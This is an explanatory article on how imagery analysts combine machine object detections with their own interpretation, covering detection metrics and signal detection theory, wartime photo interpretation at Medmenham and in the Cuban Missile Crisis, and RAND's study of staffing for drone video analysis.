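# How imagery analysts combine machine detections with their own interpretation

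## What does an imagery analyst do, and what does a detector add?

Imagery analysts are trained to find, identify and explain objects and activity in pictures and video taken from above by satellites, aircraft or drones. Most work for armed forces or intelligence agencies, and older books call them photo interpreters. They turn raw imagery into reported information, which the military calls exploitation. Over the past decade, analysts have begun to use detectors for part of this work. Detectors are programs that mark possible objects in an image. The best-known effort to bring them into military use is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017. Governments classify much of this work, so public knowledge comes mostly from military doctrine, companies that sell detectors, and experiments on people searching pictures in other settings.

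A small example of this work comes from early 2026, when MizarVision, a Shanghai company that runs AI tools over commercial satellite pictures, was posting images of American air bases in the Middle East. According to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*, the tools annotated each picture and labelled the aircraft by type. Ynetnews' *Find the F-22* described one release that showed 22 US aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, 16 of them KC-135 tankers and six of them E-3s, jets that use a large radar to watch the sky and direct fighters. Around the time the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the aviation outlet FlightGlobal listed seven E-3s and two E-11 communications jets in the company's pictures of the same base.

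The count had risen from six E-3s to seven. An analyst with both pictures has to work out whether another E-3 flew in, one was out on a flight when the satellite first passed over, or the first count was wrong. The analyst then has to address what a commander cares about, whether a seventh radar plane matters.

### Four tasks

An imagery analyst finds objects, identifies them, works out what their presence means, and reports the findings to others with a stated degree of confidence. Finding an object means noticing that something is there, such as a shape on the tarmac that is not a shadow or a fuel truck. A detector does not do all four tasks.

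How precisely an analyst can identify an object depends on how sharp the image is. An image may be sharp enough to show that an airfield has large hangars but too coarse to show whether the aircraft beside them have straight or swept wings. Detectors have the same limitation. Maxar, which sells satellite images, described a detector made by Earthcube that could distinguish 90 types of aircraft, but only in the sharpest commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground.

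In an example from Maxar, Earthcube's software put green dots on combat aircraft at Hmeimim air base in Syria. An analyst who checked earlier images would see that these aircraft, Russian-built Flanker fighters, had never been stationed there before, and would interpret their arrival as a change in the base's air defence. The dots would have looked the same if the fighters had been there for years. Although this is a vendor's illustration and not a trial, it correctly separates detecting the aircraft from judging their significance, which takes earlier images and knowledge of the base.

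Software can do some of the comparing. *Aircraft Detection*, a product of the American satellite company Planet, counts aircraft at air bases in near-daily images, sets a baseline for each airfield and sends an alert when the count departs from it. These alerts are useful, but an analyst still has to explain an unusual count, and can get the explanation wrong even when the aircraft are correctly identified. FlightGlobal reports that during the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, the Pentagon sent a group of B-2 bombers west over the Pacific to mislead people following flight-tracking software, while the strike force flew east over the Atlantic. Observers correctly identified the westbound aircraft as B-2s but could not tell from the tracks alone that the flight was a feint.

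The last task, reporting, has formal rules in the United States. *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), distinguishes how likely something is from how confident the analyst is in that judgment. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. For example, an analyst might judge that a deployment is very likely under way but have only moderate confidence because the judgment rests on one hazy picture. The directive is current policy. The Director approved it again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

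Searching images is only part of an imagery analyst's job. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which leads American work on satellite imagery and maps, gives imagery interpretation and analysis a weight of 28% in one of its certifications for imagery analysts. Candidates must also know how to find earlier imagery reports and keep the shared database of installations accurate.

A detector finds objects and identifies them as far as its list of labels allows, but it doesn't show why they are there. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* goes a little further, saying Maven's models can also characterize objects in imagery and video, and leaves it to analysts to ask the intelligence questions that supply context. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, Lopez reported a similar division from Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis.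 She said analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places everyone is already watching, and wanted machines to free them for the harder work of judging unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places. A fixed list of labels limits detectors but not all software, since NGA also expects generative AI to help analysts search for new types of objects.

### Still images and video

Analysts work with still satellite images and full-motion video, and the working day differs a good deal between the two. With a still image, the analyst can enlarge it, measure a wingspan, compare it with last month's picture, or come back to it an hour later. Full-motion video is the continuous picture from a drone or aircraft, and an analyst watching it live has to keep up with events. If the analyst looks away as a man leaves a building and gets into a car, they have to find that moment in the recording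 while the car drives on.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine publication *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017) divides exploitation into three phases. In the first, analysts check new imagery for anything of immediate significance and report within 24 hours. Second-phase reports take one to seven days and may draw on several kinds of intelligence. The third phase produces detailed studies of particular installations or activities and has no set time limit. Analysts watching live video work at the fast end of the first phase, reporting what they see over chat in near real time.

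Video also records movement, which an analyst can use as evidence and a still image cannot show. For example, a truck may stop at the same three houses every evening. The software has to match the box around an object in one frame to the right box in the next, and it may treat an object that passes under a tree as a new one when it reappears. NGA runs full-motion video and wide-area search of satellite images as separate lines of work. There is little published evidence on how the two jobs differ in practice, and the doctrine covers deadlines more than what the watching is like.

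### What a detection contains

A detection is a record whose main parts for the analyst are a box giving the object's location and size, a class label, and a confidence score. Planet's *Technical Specification* for its aircraft detector includes a sample in which the box measures 38.55 by 33.53 metres, the label is "aircraft", and the score is 0.805 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest of the record is metadata, such as the time of the image, its cloud cover and the model version.

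The size of the box would suit an airliner like the Boeing 737, but it would not confirm the type of aircraft, and the picture would not help much. Each pixel covers about 3.3 metres, so the whole aircraft takes up roughly 12 pixels by 10, which is enough to see that something plane-shaped is parked there. This low resolution explains why the label is only "aircraft", and why Planet limits the product to aircraft at least 20 metres long or wide.

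People can easily misread the score, which expresses how strongly the model's calculation favours "aircraft" over "not aircraft" at that spot. Somebody has to check detections against known cases to find out whether four in five of those scored near 0.8 are real, and the answer can change when the model is used on a new region or season. The score is also different from the confidence an analyst reports under ICD 203. A detector can give 0.99 to a plywood decoy, while an analyst may have low confidence in a judgment about a perfectly clear picture because nothing else supports it.

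### Four outcomes and three rates

Every search of a place ends in one of four ways. If a target is present, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. If there is no target, reporting one is a false alarm and reporting nothing is a correct rejection. The mapping-software company Esri describes a false alarm in which its aircraft detector marked a boat in the bay just outside San Diego's airport as an aircraft, with a score of 35%.

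Three rates summarize these outcomes. Recall is the share of real targets that the searcher finds (psychologists call it the hit rate). Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets. Prevalence is the share of the places searched that contain a target, and it doesn't depend on the searcher. The table assumes a searcher, human or machine, who reports 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm at 10% of the empty places. Only prevalence changes from row to row.

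| Prevalence | Targets in 10,000 places | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 999 | 90% | 0.9% |

The searcher is equally good in all three rows, but half the alerts are real in the top row and fewer than one in a hundred are real in the bottom row. A precision figure therefore holds only for material with about the same share of targets as the test set. Military targets are usually rare in the area searched, so a low share of real alerts is normal in this work.

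Planet's specification gives its detector a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.87. Of 100 large aircraft on the ground, the software would mark 78 and miss 22, and about 12 of its 90 or so boxes would enclose something else. If 20 large aircraft stood on an airfield all week without moving, the detector would mark about 16 of them on a typical day and add about two false boxes. If its misses fell at random, the number of aircraft it found would vary by about two from one day to the next. An analyst who saw the count on such a feed rise from six to seven should therefore suspect a counting error before a deployment.

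A single "accuracy" figure does not show any of this. Planet (2026) announced that a detector aboard its Pelican-4 satellite had detected aircraft at Alice Springs airport, Australia, with 80% accuracy, but did not state how many of the errors were missed aircraft and how many were false boxes. Accuracy can be nearly meaningless where targets are rare. In the table's bottom row, for example, a searcher who never reported anything would be correct for 99.9% of the places.

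### Sensitivity and criterion

Recall and false alarms tend to rise and fall together. A searcher who reports every smudge will miss few targets but waste people's time on false alarms. Waiting for certainty reduces the false alarms but means missing more targets. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, has separate measures for how well a searcher can tell targets from other things and how readily the searcher reports a target.

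The theory supposes that each place gives the searcher some amount of evidence. Empty places give varying amounts, in a bell curve. Places with a target give more on average, in a second bell curve of the same width, and the two overlap. The searcher sets a cutoff and reports whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cutoff sits from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from two observable rates:

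d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The false alarm rate is the share of empty places that the searcher reports, which people often confuse with the share of alerts that are false.

A lenient searcher might have 90% hits and 10% false alarms. Sensitivity (d') is then 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and the criterion (c) is 0, exactly midway between the target and non-target distributions. A strict searcher might have 70% hits and 2.1% false alarms. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(2.1%) is −2.03, d' is again about 2.56, but c is about 0.75. The two searchers are equally able to tell an aircraft from a boat, but they make different errors. Among 10,000 places, 100 of which hold a target, the strict searcher misses 30 targets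 and raises about 208 false alarms, while the lenient one misses 10 and raises 990.

Which of them is better depends on how much harm a miss does and who has to look through the false alarms. The distinction between d' and c matters because the remedies differ. Sharper pictures, better training or a better model can raise d'. Telling an analyst to "be more careful" may only move c, and so may changing a detector's confidence threshold, the score a detection must reach before an analyst sees it. Planet's *Analytic Feeds Viewer* has a filter of this kind for new roads and buildings, and its guide warns that a higher setting removes false positives at the risk of dropping some true ones.

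The formulas suit a laboratory, where each trial is one picture with or without a target. They fit a detector at work less well, because an airfield has no definite number of empty places. Planet's 12 false boxes give a false alarm rate of 12% if one counts 100 empty places and 0.12% if one counts 10,000, so d' is either 1.95 or 3.8 for the same detections. This is a good reason for engineers to publish precision and recall, and for readers to distrust a detector's d' when the method of counting isn't given.

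### Three ways to divide the work

A person and a detector can share a search in three orders, and the order alone changes what the pair will miss.

In the machine-first arrangement, the detector searches all the imagery and the analyst sees only its alerts. This makes it possible to cover the thousands of airfields that Planet's detector checks each day. Maxar describes an example at Taminhint airport in Libya. Earthcube's graphs had shown no combat or transport aircraft there, so no analyst needed to spend hours on the site until an alert drew attention to a transport plane. A person then saw that the plane was loading or unloading armoured vehicles. If the software had missed the plane, nobody would have opened the image. The pair can't find any aircraft the detector misses, and it loses more if the analyst rejects correct detections. With Planet's figure, 78 of 100 aircraft reach the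 analyst, and if the analyst confirms nine in ten of those, the pair finds about 70.

In the concurrent arrangement, the analyst sees the whole image with the detector's boxes already drawn on it. In principle, the analyst can catch what the detector missed and dismiss what it marked wrongly. But simply adding their separate performance doesn't predict how well they do together, because the boxes influence where the analyst looks and for how long.

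In the person-first arrangement, the analyst searches the image unaided and commits to an answer before seeing the detector's output, which serves as a check. If the analyst finds 90 of 100 aircraft, a detector with a recall of 0.78 would mark about eight of the remaining ten, bringing the total to about 98 if the analyst accepted every correct mark. This assumes the detector does as well on the aircraft the analyst missed as on the others. In practice, aircraft under netting or in deep shadow are hard for both to find, so the gain would be smaller. The analyst also still has to search every image and then review the detector's extra marks, so this order is practical for a few important sites but not for all the airfields in the world.

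## How do analysts interpret images without a machine's help?

Photo interpreters worked without machine detection throughout the Second World War and most of the Cold War. They used prints, magnifying glasses, files of older photographs, and information from spies, prisoners and intercepted signals. For example, in 1943 British interpreters found the V-1, a German flying bomb, in photographs of a test site on the Baltic coast. In October 1962 American interpreters found Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba.

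### Three phases at Medmenham

RAF Medmenham, a station in a country house west of London, was the centre of British photo interpretation from 1941. Douglas Kendall, one of its leading interpreters, described its methods in a paper in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Photographic Reconnaissance in World War II* (1991). He thought good interpretation needed complete coverage of the target, photographs frequent enough to reveal changes, specialists in each subject, and a single place to collect all the photographs.

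The work ran in three phases. First-phase interpreters waited at the airfield and reported enemy movements within an hour of the aircraft's arrival, often reading the negatives before anyone had made prints. In the second phase, staff at Medmenham gathered the photographs of the previous 24 hours and compared them with earlier ones of the same places. In the third phase, more than twenty specialist units each followed a single activity for as long as the war required. Every six months, for example, they reported how many U-boats the Germans were building and when these would probably enter service. Current American doctrine has the same three phases but allows up to 24 hours for the first.

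Diana Cussons, who spent most of her wartime service in the second phase, recalled 12-hour shifts with never more than seven people on duty. After a day of clear skies over Europe, the photographs arrived in piles. She first had to work out what place a pile showed, which could take hours if a frame held only a German warship and a speck of rock. She then fetched the previous photographs of that place and looked for differences, such as more barges at Calais or fewer aircraft on an airfield. Her report had to go out within 24 hours.

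Comparing photographs could even reveal an object too blurred to recognise. In 1940 the physicist R. V. Jones, who worked for British air intelligence, was looking for the radio stations that guided German bombers to their targets. Each had a turntable about 100 feet across, and the photographs were hardly sharp enough to show one. Jones found his first station near Cap de la Hague in Normandy because its cross-beam had changed position between one photograph and the next.

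Medmenham's early recruits included a botanist, two oil-company geologists and an archaeologist, several of whom had used air photographs in their own fields. Their specialist knowledge sometimes prevented a serious mistake. In March 1945 Jones was watching a district of southern Germany where the Allies had traced German nuclear physicists, and construction began on several hillsides. He was about to warn Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, when Kendall, a geologist, noticed that all the new works lay along a seam of shale. The Germans were trying to extract oil from it.

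Formal training eventually lasted three to four weeks. Students wrote reports on real photographs, using maps and earlier information, and instructors marked their work against the reports Medmenham had issued. Analysts may lose this kind of practice when machines search the images first.

### Scale, depth and height

An interpreter can identify an object only if it is large enough on the print. Kendall wrote that at a scale of 1:60,000 his colleagues could recognise roads and railways but not identify the traffic on them. A six-metre lorry would have been a tenth of a millimetre long on the print.

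The scale of a vertical photograph is the focal length of the lens divided by the height of the camera above the ground. Spitfires flew at around 30,000 feet to avoid German fighters, so they needed a longer lens to increase the scale. A 36-inch lens, one of several for the RAF's F52 camera, gives a scale of 3 feet divided by 30,000 feet, or 1:10,000. At that scale the lorry covers 0.6 millimetres, which is small but workable under a magnifying glass. Enlarging the print helped less than people hoped. At one meeting of a British air photography committee, a scientist from Kodak said he could see more in the original-size prints, and another member replied that enlargements were still necessary "to convince the Air Marshals".

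Interpreters used stereoscopes to see depth in aerial photographs. The camera took overlapping photographs as the aircraft flew, so each building appeared in at least two of them, taken from different positions. A stereoscope shows one photograph to each eye, and the brain merges the pair into a scene with depth. A person looking down from 30,000 feet sees almost no depth because human eyes are only six or seven centimetres apart. The two camera positions could be hundreds of metres apart, so the photographs captured depth that the eye would miss. Some students found it hard to see the effect, but most learned to in time.

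Shadows gave a second way to measure height:

height = length of shadow × tan(elevation of the sun)

The date, time and latitude determine the sun's elevation, which analysts can use to calculate an object's height from its shadow. If the sun stood 30 degrees above the horizon and a tower's shadow measured one millimetre on a 1:10,000 print, the shadow was 10 metres long on the ground and the tower was about 5.8 metres tall. Some students had done no arithmetic for years and found even scale very difficult, so the school left these height calculations to specialists.

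### A second search at Peenemünde

In April 1943 the Air Ministry ordered Medmenham to look for German secret weapons. *Searching for German Secret Weapons (19 APR 1943)* (2026), by the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence, quotes the order, which covered long-range guns, remote-controlled rockets and "some sort of tube out of which a rocket could be squirted". Constance Babington Smith, who had written for an aviation magazine before the war, led the section that studied aircraft. It concentrated on Peenemünde, a suspected weapons centre on the Baltic.

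*Constance Babington Smith* (Hendrix, 2019) describes how Babington Smith interpreted photographs of the airfield at Peenemünde. She saw small burn marks in the grass and inferred that jet or rocket engines had made them. She then saw four tailless aircraft of an unfamiliar type. One had moved by the time of a second set of photographs, so the Germans were already testing the aircraft. She named the type P-30, for Peenemünde and its wingspan of 30 feet. It was the Messerschmitt Me 163, a rocket fighter.

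British intelligence then asked her to search the Peenemünde photographs again for something smaller than the P-30. After days of studying them with a stereo viewer and a magnifying glass, she found a cross-shaped object less than a millimetre long on the print, and calculated that its wings spanned about 20 feet. *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, dates the sighting to 3 October 1943. Interpreters then re-examined earlier photographs and found two more of the same aircraft.

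The V-1's wings in fact spanned 16 to 17.5 feet, depending on the model. On a 1:10,000 print, the difference between 17.5 feet and her figure of 20 feet is less than a tenth of a millimetre.

Interpreters had already searched some of these pictures without reporting the small aircraft. Babington Smith found one after a spoken instruction about size, and her colleagues then found others. The instruction was a cue, like a detector's box, although it described what to look for and a box marks where to look. The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment because she also spent many more hours on the photographs the second time, which may explain some of the gain. Laboratory studies of cued search can separate the effect of the cue from that of the extra time.

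The cue came from outside the photographs. In June 1943 a well-placed source had reported "an air mine with wings", and in August another wrote of experiments with pilotless aircraft. A Dane who found a prototype in the sand on the island of Bornholm had sent a sketch. By the time Babington Smith searched again, British intelligence had a rough description of the weapon.

### The ramp

The interpreters had found a small aircraft, but they did not know how the Germans meant to launch it. On 28 October an agent reported a concrete platform with its axis pointing at London, in a wood near Abbeville in northern France. Photographs confirmed the platform and showed three plain buildings and long structures shaped like skis. Within a fortnight interpreters had found 29 more of these "ski sites".

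The connection with Peenemünde came partly by luck. On 28 November an RAF crew went to photograph bomb damage in Berlin, found the city under cloud, and photographed the airfields at Peenemünde and nearby Zempin instead. The buildings at Zempin matched those at the ski sites. According to *Operation CROSSBOW*, from Britain's National Collection of Aerial Photography (NCAP), interpreters found a tiny pilotless aircraft at the bottom of a launch ramp at Peenemünde.

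Babington Smith had noticed the ramp in slightly older pictures. In her account, quoted by the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence, she could tell from the shadow that it was "banked up with earth" and supported a rail that sloped upwards. Her colleagues had seen similar features before and assumed they had something to do with dredging. Misinterpreting the ramps was a different failure from overlooking the small aircraft. A detection box around each ramp would have corrected the mistake only if its label had been right.

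The sources disagree about when this happened. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, reports that Babington Smith recognised an aircraft above a ramp in May 1943. May is probably a mistake, because the description closely matches the photograph of 28 November.

### Where the craft went wrong

The interpreters and their scientific advisers did worse with the V-2, the long-range rocket the Germans were developing at the same site. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of a British official history, records that an April 1943 review of photographs from four flights over Peenemünde found no decisive evidence of rockets. In June, new photographs showed rockets lying in the open, which interpreters estimated to be about 38 feet long and 7 feet in diameter. The finished weapon was 46 feet long, although some of the rockets in the photographs may have lacked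 their warheads.

Experts made much larger errors when they estimated the rocket's weight. They did not know what fuel the Germans used, and most assumed a solid propellant such as cordite, which would mean a rocket of this size weighed 60 to 100 tons. The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen and weighed nearly 13 tons. A prisoner had mentioned alcohol, but the British had no particular reason to believe him over other informants.

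The false weight led several scientists with excellent credentials to insist that the rocket needed a push at the start, most likely from a giant mortar. Their claim was another verbal cue, and analysts spent a good deal of effort looking for mortars in the photographs. There were none, because the V-2 could take off from a simple platform of concrete or wooden sleepers.

Cherwell doubted that the rocket existed. He thought the Germans were unlikely to build a 60-ton missile, and he took the lack of camouflage at Peenemünde as evidence of a hoax. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the inquiry, replied that nobody would stage a hoax that was likely to get such a valuable station bombed. Both men accepted that the objects were in the photographs. Sandys was right that the rocket existed, though he too had given the incorrect weight of 60 tons.

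It is hard to say how good the interpreters were overall, because most of these accounts come from participants or official historians, who tend to remember the great discoveries. Calculating Medmenham's recall would require a list of everything that stood on the ground, including what nobody noticed, and the histories contain no such list.

### San Cristóbal, October 1962

The American interpreters in 1962 had to work against an official judgment about the Soviet build-up in Cuba. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in a joint assessment, called a Special National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not increase the risk by doing anything as provocative as placing nuclear weapons there. They based this conclusion on Soviet policy and past practice.

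The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *13 Days Over Cuba* describes other evidence that pointed the opposite way. Cuban refugees and other sources told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) about suspicious military activity and advanced weapons. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, picked up signals that might relate to a missile deployment. Many of these reports and signals concerned the area around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, so a U-2 spy plane photographed it on 14 October. Eight cans of film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in Washington shortly before ten the next morning.

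Vincent DiRenzo led the team that examined the film. It showed long objects under canvas, which could have been almost anything to an untrained eye. In *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis* (White, 2012), DiRenzo recalls that he was certain of the identification but that convincing others was no "slam dunk".

Canvas hides an object's markings and surface detail, but an interpreter who knows the scale of the film can still measure its length and compare it with the dimensions of known missiles. Jay Quantrill, NPIC's missile specialist, had compiled "black books" that included photographs taken by Western attachés at military parades in Moscow. NPIC also had Soviet technical reports and weapons manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet citizen who spied for the West. From these sources the team obtained design details and measurements, and identified the objects as SS-4s, missiles with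 a range of about 1,100 nautical miles. President Kennedy learned of the finding on the morning of 16 October.

In signal detection theory's terms, the September estimate gave interpreters a reason to set a strict criterion, which meant requiring a lot of evidence before they reported missiles. The refugee reports and intercepted signals gave them reasons to relax it. Those sources also determined where the aircraft flew, and therefore whether the missile sites were photographed at all.

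Within days the White House needed to know when the missiles could be fired, so interpreters turned to other clues. A photograph taken on 25 October showed tracks in the ground leading to one of the missile tents, and analysts took them as a sign that a missile there was nearly ready. By 27 October, intelligence indicated that three of the four medium-range sites at San Cristóbal and two at Sagua la Grande were operational.

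### Reading crates

Interpreters had also been studying the cargo on Soviet ships, a practice nicknamed "crate-ology". The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published several of NPIC's pictures. One, from September 1962, shows crates that NPIC judged to contain Komar guided-missile patrol boats. The version for briefings has an image of a Komar laid over the crate. Another picture, dated 28 September, shows the ship *Kasimov* carrying crated Il-28 bomber fuselages to Cuba.

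The overlay suggests that interpreters compared a crate's size and proportions with those of equipment they already knew, and ruled out whatever would not fit. This method narrows the possibilities but cannot prove what is inside, since a crate built for a bomber could be empty or hold something else. Better evidence of the Il-28s came in October, when reconnaissance flights over Cuba found the bombers themselves.

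### Eight clues

Analysts work from visible clues called the elements of interpretation. Textbooks list them slightly differently, but the usual ones are size, shape, shadow, tone, texture, pattern and association. Change over time is another when there is an earlier image. The table shows what remains of each element in a detection that consists of a box and a label.

| Clue | Example | What one box with a label keeps |
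|---|---|---|
| Size | A 20-foot wingspan separated the V-1 from the P-30 | A rough length and width |
| Shape | The Me 163 had no tailplane | Only what the label implies |
| Shadow | Shadow revealed the banked earth of the V-1 ramp | Nothing |
| Tone (light or dark) | Rocket engines left dark scorch marks on grass | Nothing |
| Texture (rough or smooth) | Newly dug soil looks rougher than the turf around it | Nothing |
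| Pattern | The ski sites had the same set of buildings | Nothing, though many boxes together may show it |
| Association | Tracks led to a missile tent | Nothing, unless the software also marks the tracks |
| Change over time | A cross-beam turned between two photographs | Nothing, until someone compares it with earlier detections |

An analyst who sees the detector's box drawn on the image still has all eight clues, but loses clues when working only from a count, a list of detections or a tightly cropped picture. The detector may well use shadow and tone to calculate its score, but an analyst can't tell which clues it used from a box, a label and a number. Babington Smith could point to the shadow and explain why it meant a ramp, so her colleagues could argue with her reasoning.

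Even size is less reliable in a detector's output than the table suggests. Many detectors draw boxes with sides parallel to the edges of the image. A missile 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, lying diagonally, fits inside a square box about 15.6 metres on each side. An analyst who took the missile's length from the side of the box would underestimate it by more than four metres, a serious error when the identification depends on length. Some detectors avoid this problem by rotating their boxes to fit the object.

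Analysts sometimes find an object that no existing label fits. Babington Smith's section did not know what the small aircraft later identified as the V-1 was, so they called it P-20, after Peenemünde and its approximate wingspan of 20 feet. The name included only what they had established. A detector with a fixed list of known German aircraft would have had to label it as a different aircraft or leave it unmarked.

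## Why did imagery outgrow the analysts who had to watch it?

The interpreters at Medmenham could put a print down and come back to it. From the early 2000s, American drones over Afghanistan and Iraq sent back live video, and the US Air Force had someone watch all of it as it arrived. Only a handful of its aircraft there could supply video at the start of those wars, but within about ten years it had hundreds.

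*The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, described the analysts who watched video from aircraft. RAND's researchers visited the ground stations that received the video, often on the other side of the world from the aircraft. They also visited the control room of a reality television show, whose crew likewise watched many cameras around the clock.

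### A video crew

Each crew watched video from one camera. Predator and Reaper drones had a narrow field of view, which airmen compared to looking through a soda straw. One imagery analyst watched the screen at all times and called out what happened. A second analyst typed these observations into chat rooms, because the first could not type without looking away. A tactical communicator passed information between the crew and the ground unit it supported, a report editor made annotated images and written reports, and a supervisor ran the crew.

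The jobs overlapped, and sites divided them differently. Whoever handled communications also had to keep in touch with the drone's pilot and camera operator, mostly by text, and analysts commonly had a dozen chat rooms open at once. The Air Force's official standard was seven posts per crew, but the larger sites usually filled three or four. At one site, RAND's researchers saw an analyst ask the report editor to write up an incident from an hour earlier and hand over a sketch on a sticky note to show which screenshots to use.

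Shifts lasted 12 hours at most sites until the Air Force cut them to eight for video crews (Hollock, 2017, *Flexibility Versus Expertise*). Lieutenant General John Shanahan, a Pentagon intelligence director, said that analysts stared at screens for six to 11 hours at a time and were doing the same thing as the photo interpreters of the Second World War (AIwire, 2017). The comparison is only partly right, because Diana Cussons, one of those interpreters, spent much of her shift comparing new photographs with old ones, and an analyst watching a live screen has no time for that.

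### How many people one camera needs

A camera that never switches off needs far more people than its crew has seats:

people = posts × 168 ÷ productive hours per person per week

Filling seven posts for all 168 hours of a week takes 1,176 hours of work. If each person works 30 hours a week after leave, illness and training, the camera needs about 39 people. RAND's figure was 30 video analysts for each round-the-clock patrol, or about 39 productive hours a week each. At that rate, the three or four posts that sites actually filled need around 15 people. Even a single post takes four to six people.

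Hollock, an Air Force major, gave the total as more than 30,000 hours of video a month, a figure from a 2012 dissertation. About 41 cameras running nonstop would produce that much. At 30 analysts per camera, they would need about 1,200 people. The Air Force's whole exploitation network had 5,400 staff, although many of them worked on still images, intercepted signals or maintenance. The workload was heavy but manageable. The alarming forecasts were about a new kind of camera.

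### Gorgon Stare and the 117,000

In 2011 the Air Force began putting a sensor called Gorgon Stare on some Reaper drones. An ordinary drone camera covered tens or hundreds of square metres at a useful resolution, while Gorgon Stare covered several square kilometres at two frames a second. Analysts could extract ten or more separate views from its picture, each about as wide as an ordinary drone's. The next version was due to use ARGUS, a 1.8-gigapixel system that could cover more than 100 square kilometres and supply 65 views.

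ARGUS would record nine billion pixels a second at five frames a second, the low end of the estimates RAND cited. Standard-definition video has about 300,000 pixels per frame and runs at 30 frames a second, so ARGUS would produce roughly a thousand times as much raw data. The Air Force could not send whole pictures to its ground stations in real time and planned to send only the selected views.

RAND reported a projection that the number of views would rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015 (60 aircraft with 65 views each would give 3,900). It then calculated that 3,900 views, at 30 analysts each, would require 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force. RAND called this a "fictitious 'scare number'" because the calculation gave every view a full official crew day and night, whether or not anything was happening in it.

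Officials repeated the figure with less care. Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, said in a speech that RAND had found a need for more than 100,000 analysts by 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*. In Air Force Magazine's *Focusing ISR* (2013), he compared about 6,000 existing analysts with a need for over 100,000 by about 2015, and the article also mentions "110,000 new people". He used the number to argue for better software, since nobody expected the Air Force to grow by a third. But RAND had presented it as the result of a naive multiplication, and it changes greatly with the assumptions. The last row below uses an invented share of one view in ten.

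| Assumption | Views watched live | Analysts per view | Total analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official crew on every view | 3,900 | 30 | 117,000 |
| Smallest usual crew on every view | 3,900 | 15 | 58,500 |
| Smallest usual crew on one view in ten | 390 | 15 | 5,850 |

The last total is close to the 6,000 analysts James already had, though they also had other work. Meanwhile, the Air Force's enthusiasm for Gorgon Stare faded. In late 2013 only a few Reapers carried it, and some of its funding was on hold.

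### Did every frame need watching?

Giving each analyst more screens would have reduced the number of analysts needed, but they would have missed more events. RAND cited British experiments from the 1970s in which observers watched staged footage of a prison and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. They caught every incident with one screen, 83–84% with four or nine, and 64% or fewer with 16. RAND concluded that a live feed supporting troops in danger still needed its own analyst.

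Many feeds were less eventful. Hollock notes that a drone studying the daily routine of a place could circle it for an entire shift without showing anything significant. The camera operator and intelligence staff with the ground unit were also watching the feed. RAND thought they might cover the less urgent missions between them, but wanted more study first.

The Air Force had little evidence for deciding which hours it could skip. *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence* (Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) found that many units could not regularly assess their surveillance. Those that did tended to count hours flown rather than assess whether the information had served the mission. Uneventful video can also be valuable. An analyst who wants to say that nobody buried a bomb beside a road last night needs a person or program to have checked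 the whole night. However, an analyst could do that check the next morning, in fast-forward.

### Remedies before deep learning

RAND's main proposal was to assign crews to areas instead of aircraft. A small crew would handle live work for one area, while a shared pool of analysts worked through still images and recorded video until the crew called on them. In RAND's hypothetical day in Baghdad, the crew starts with five people, grows as patrols set out, reaches 14 when someone fires a mortar, and is back to five by evening. It averages about seven people over the 24 hours, half its peak. This reduces the number of analysts needed by less than the average suggests, because the extra analysts must already be on duty in the pool.

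Some of RAND's other ideas were cheap. It recommended putting every feed in a room on one shared display, as television studios do, and the television professionals it interviewed could hardly believe the Air Force didn't do so already. Analysts in Kansas had connected a TiVo, a household video recorder, to replay the feed on a 20-to-30-second delay. When one analyst called out an incident, a colleague could check it on the delayed screen.

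Software could also do part of the watching. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) recommended programs that direct analysts to significant frames, and considered background subtraction ready for use in the near term. With this technique, a program builds a picture of the scene without its moving parts and compares each new frame with it. Pixels that differ by more than a set amount probably belong to something that moved. The program groups neighbouring pixels of this kind into objects, and an analyst can skip the stretches of video that contain none.

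Background subtraction works best with a fixed camera. A drone's camera moves, so the program must first line up the frames, and any error makes the edges of buildings appear to move. Swaying trees and drifting shadows also cause false alarms. Tracking is harder with wide-area sensors because their frames are far apart in time. At two frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about seven metres between frames, more than its own length, and in traffic the program may confuse it with the car behind. Background subtraction also cannot distinguish a car from a goat, and it misses parked trucks.

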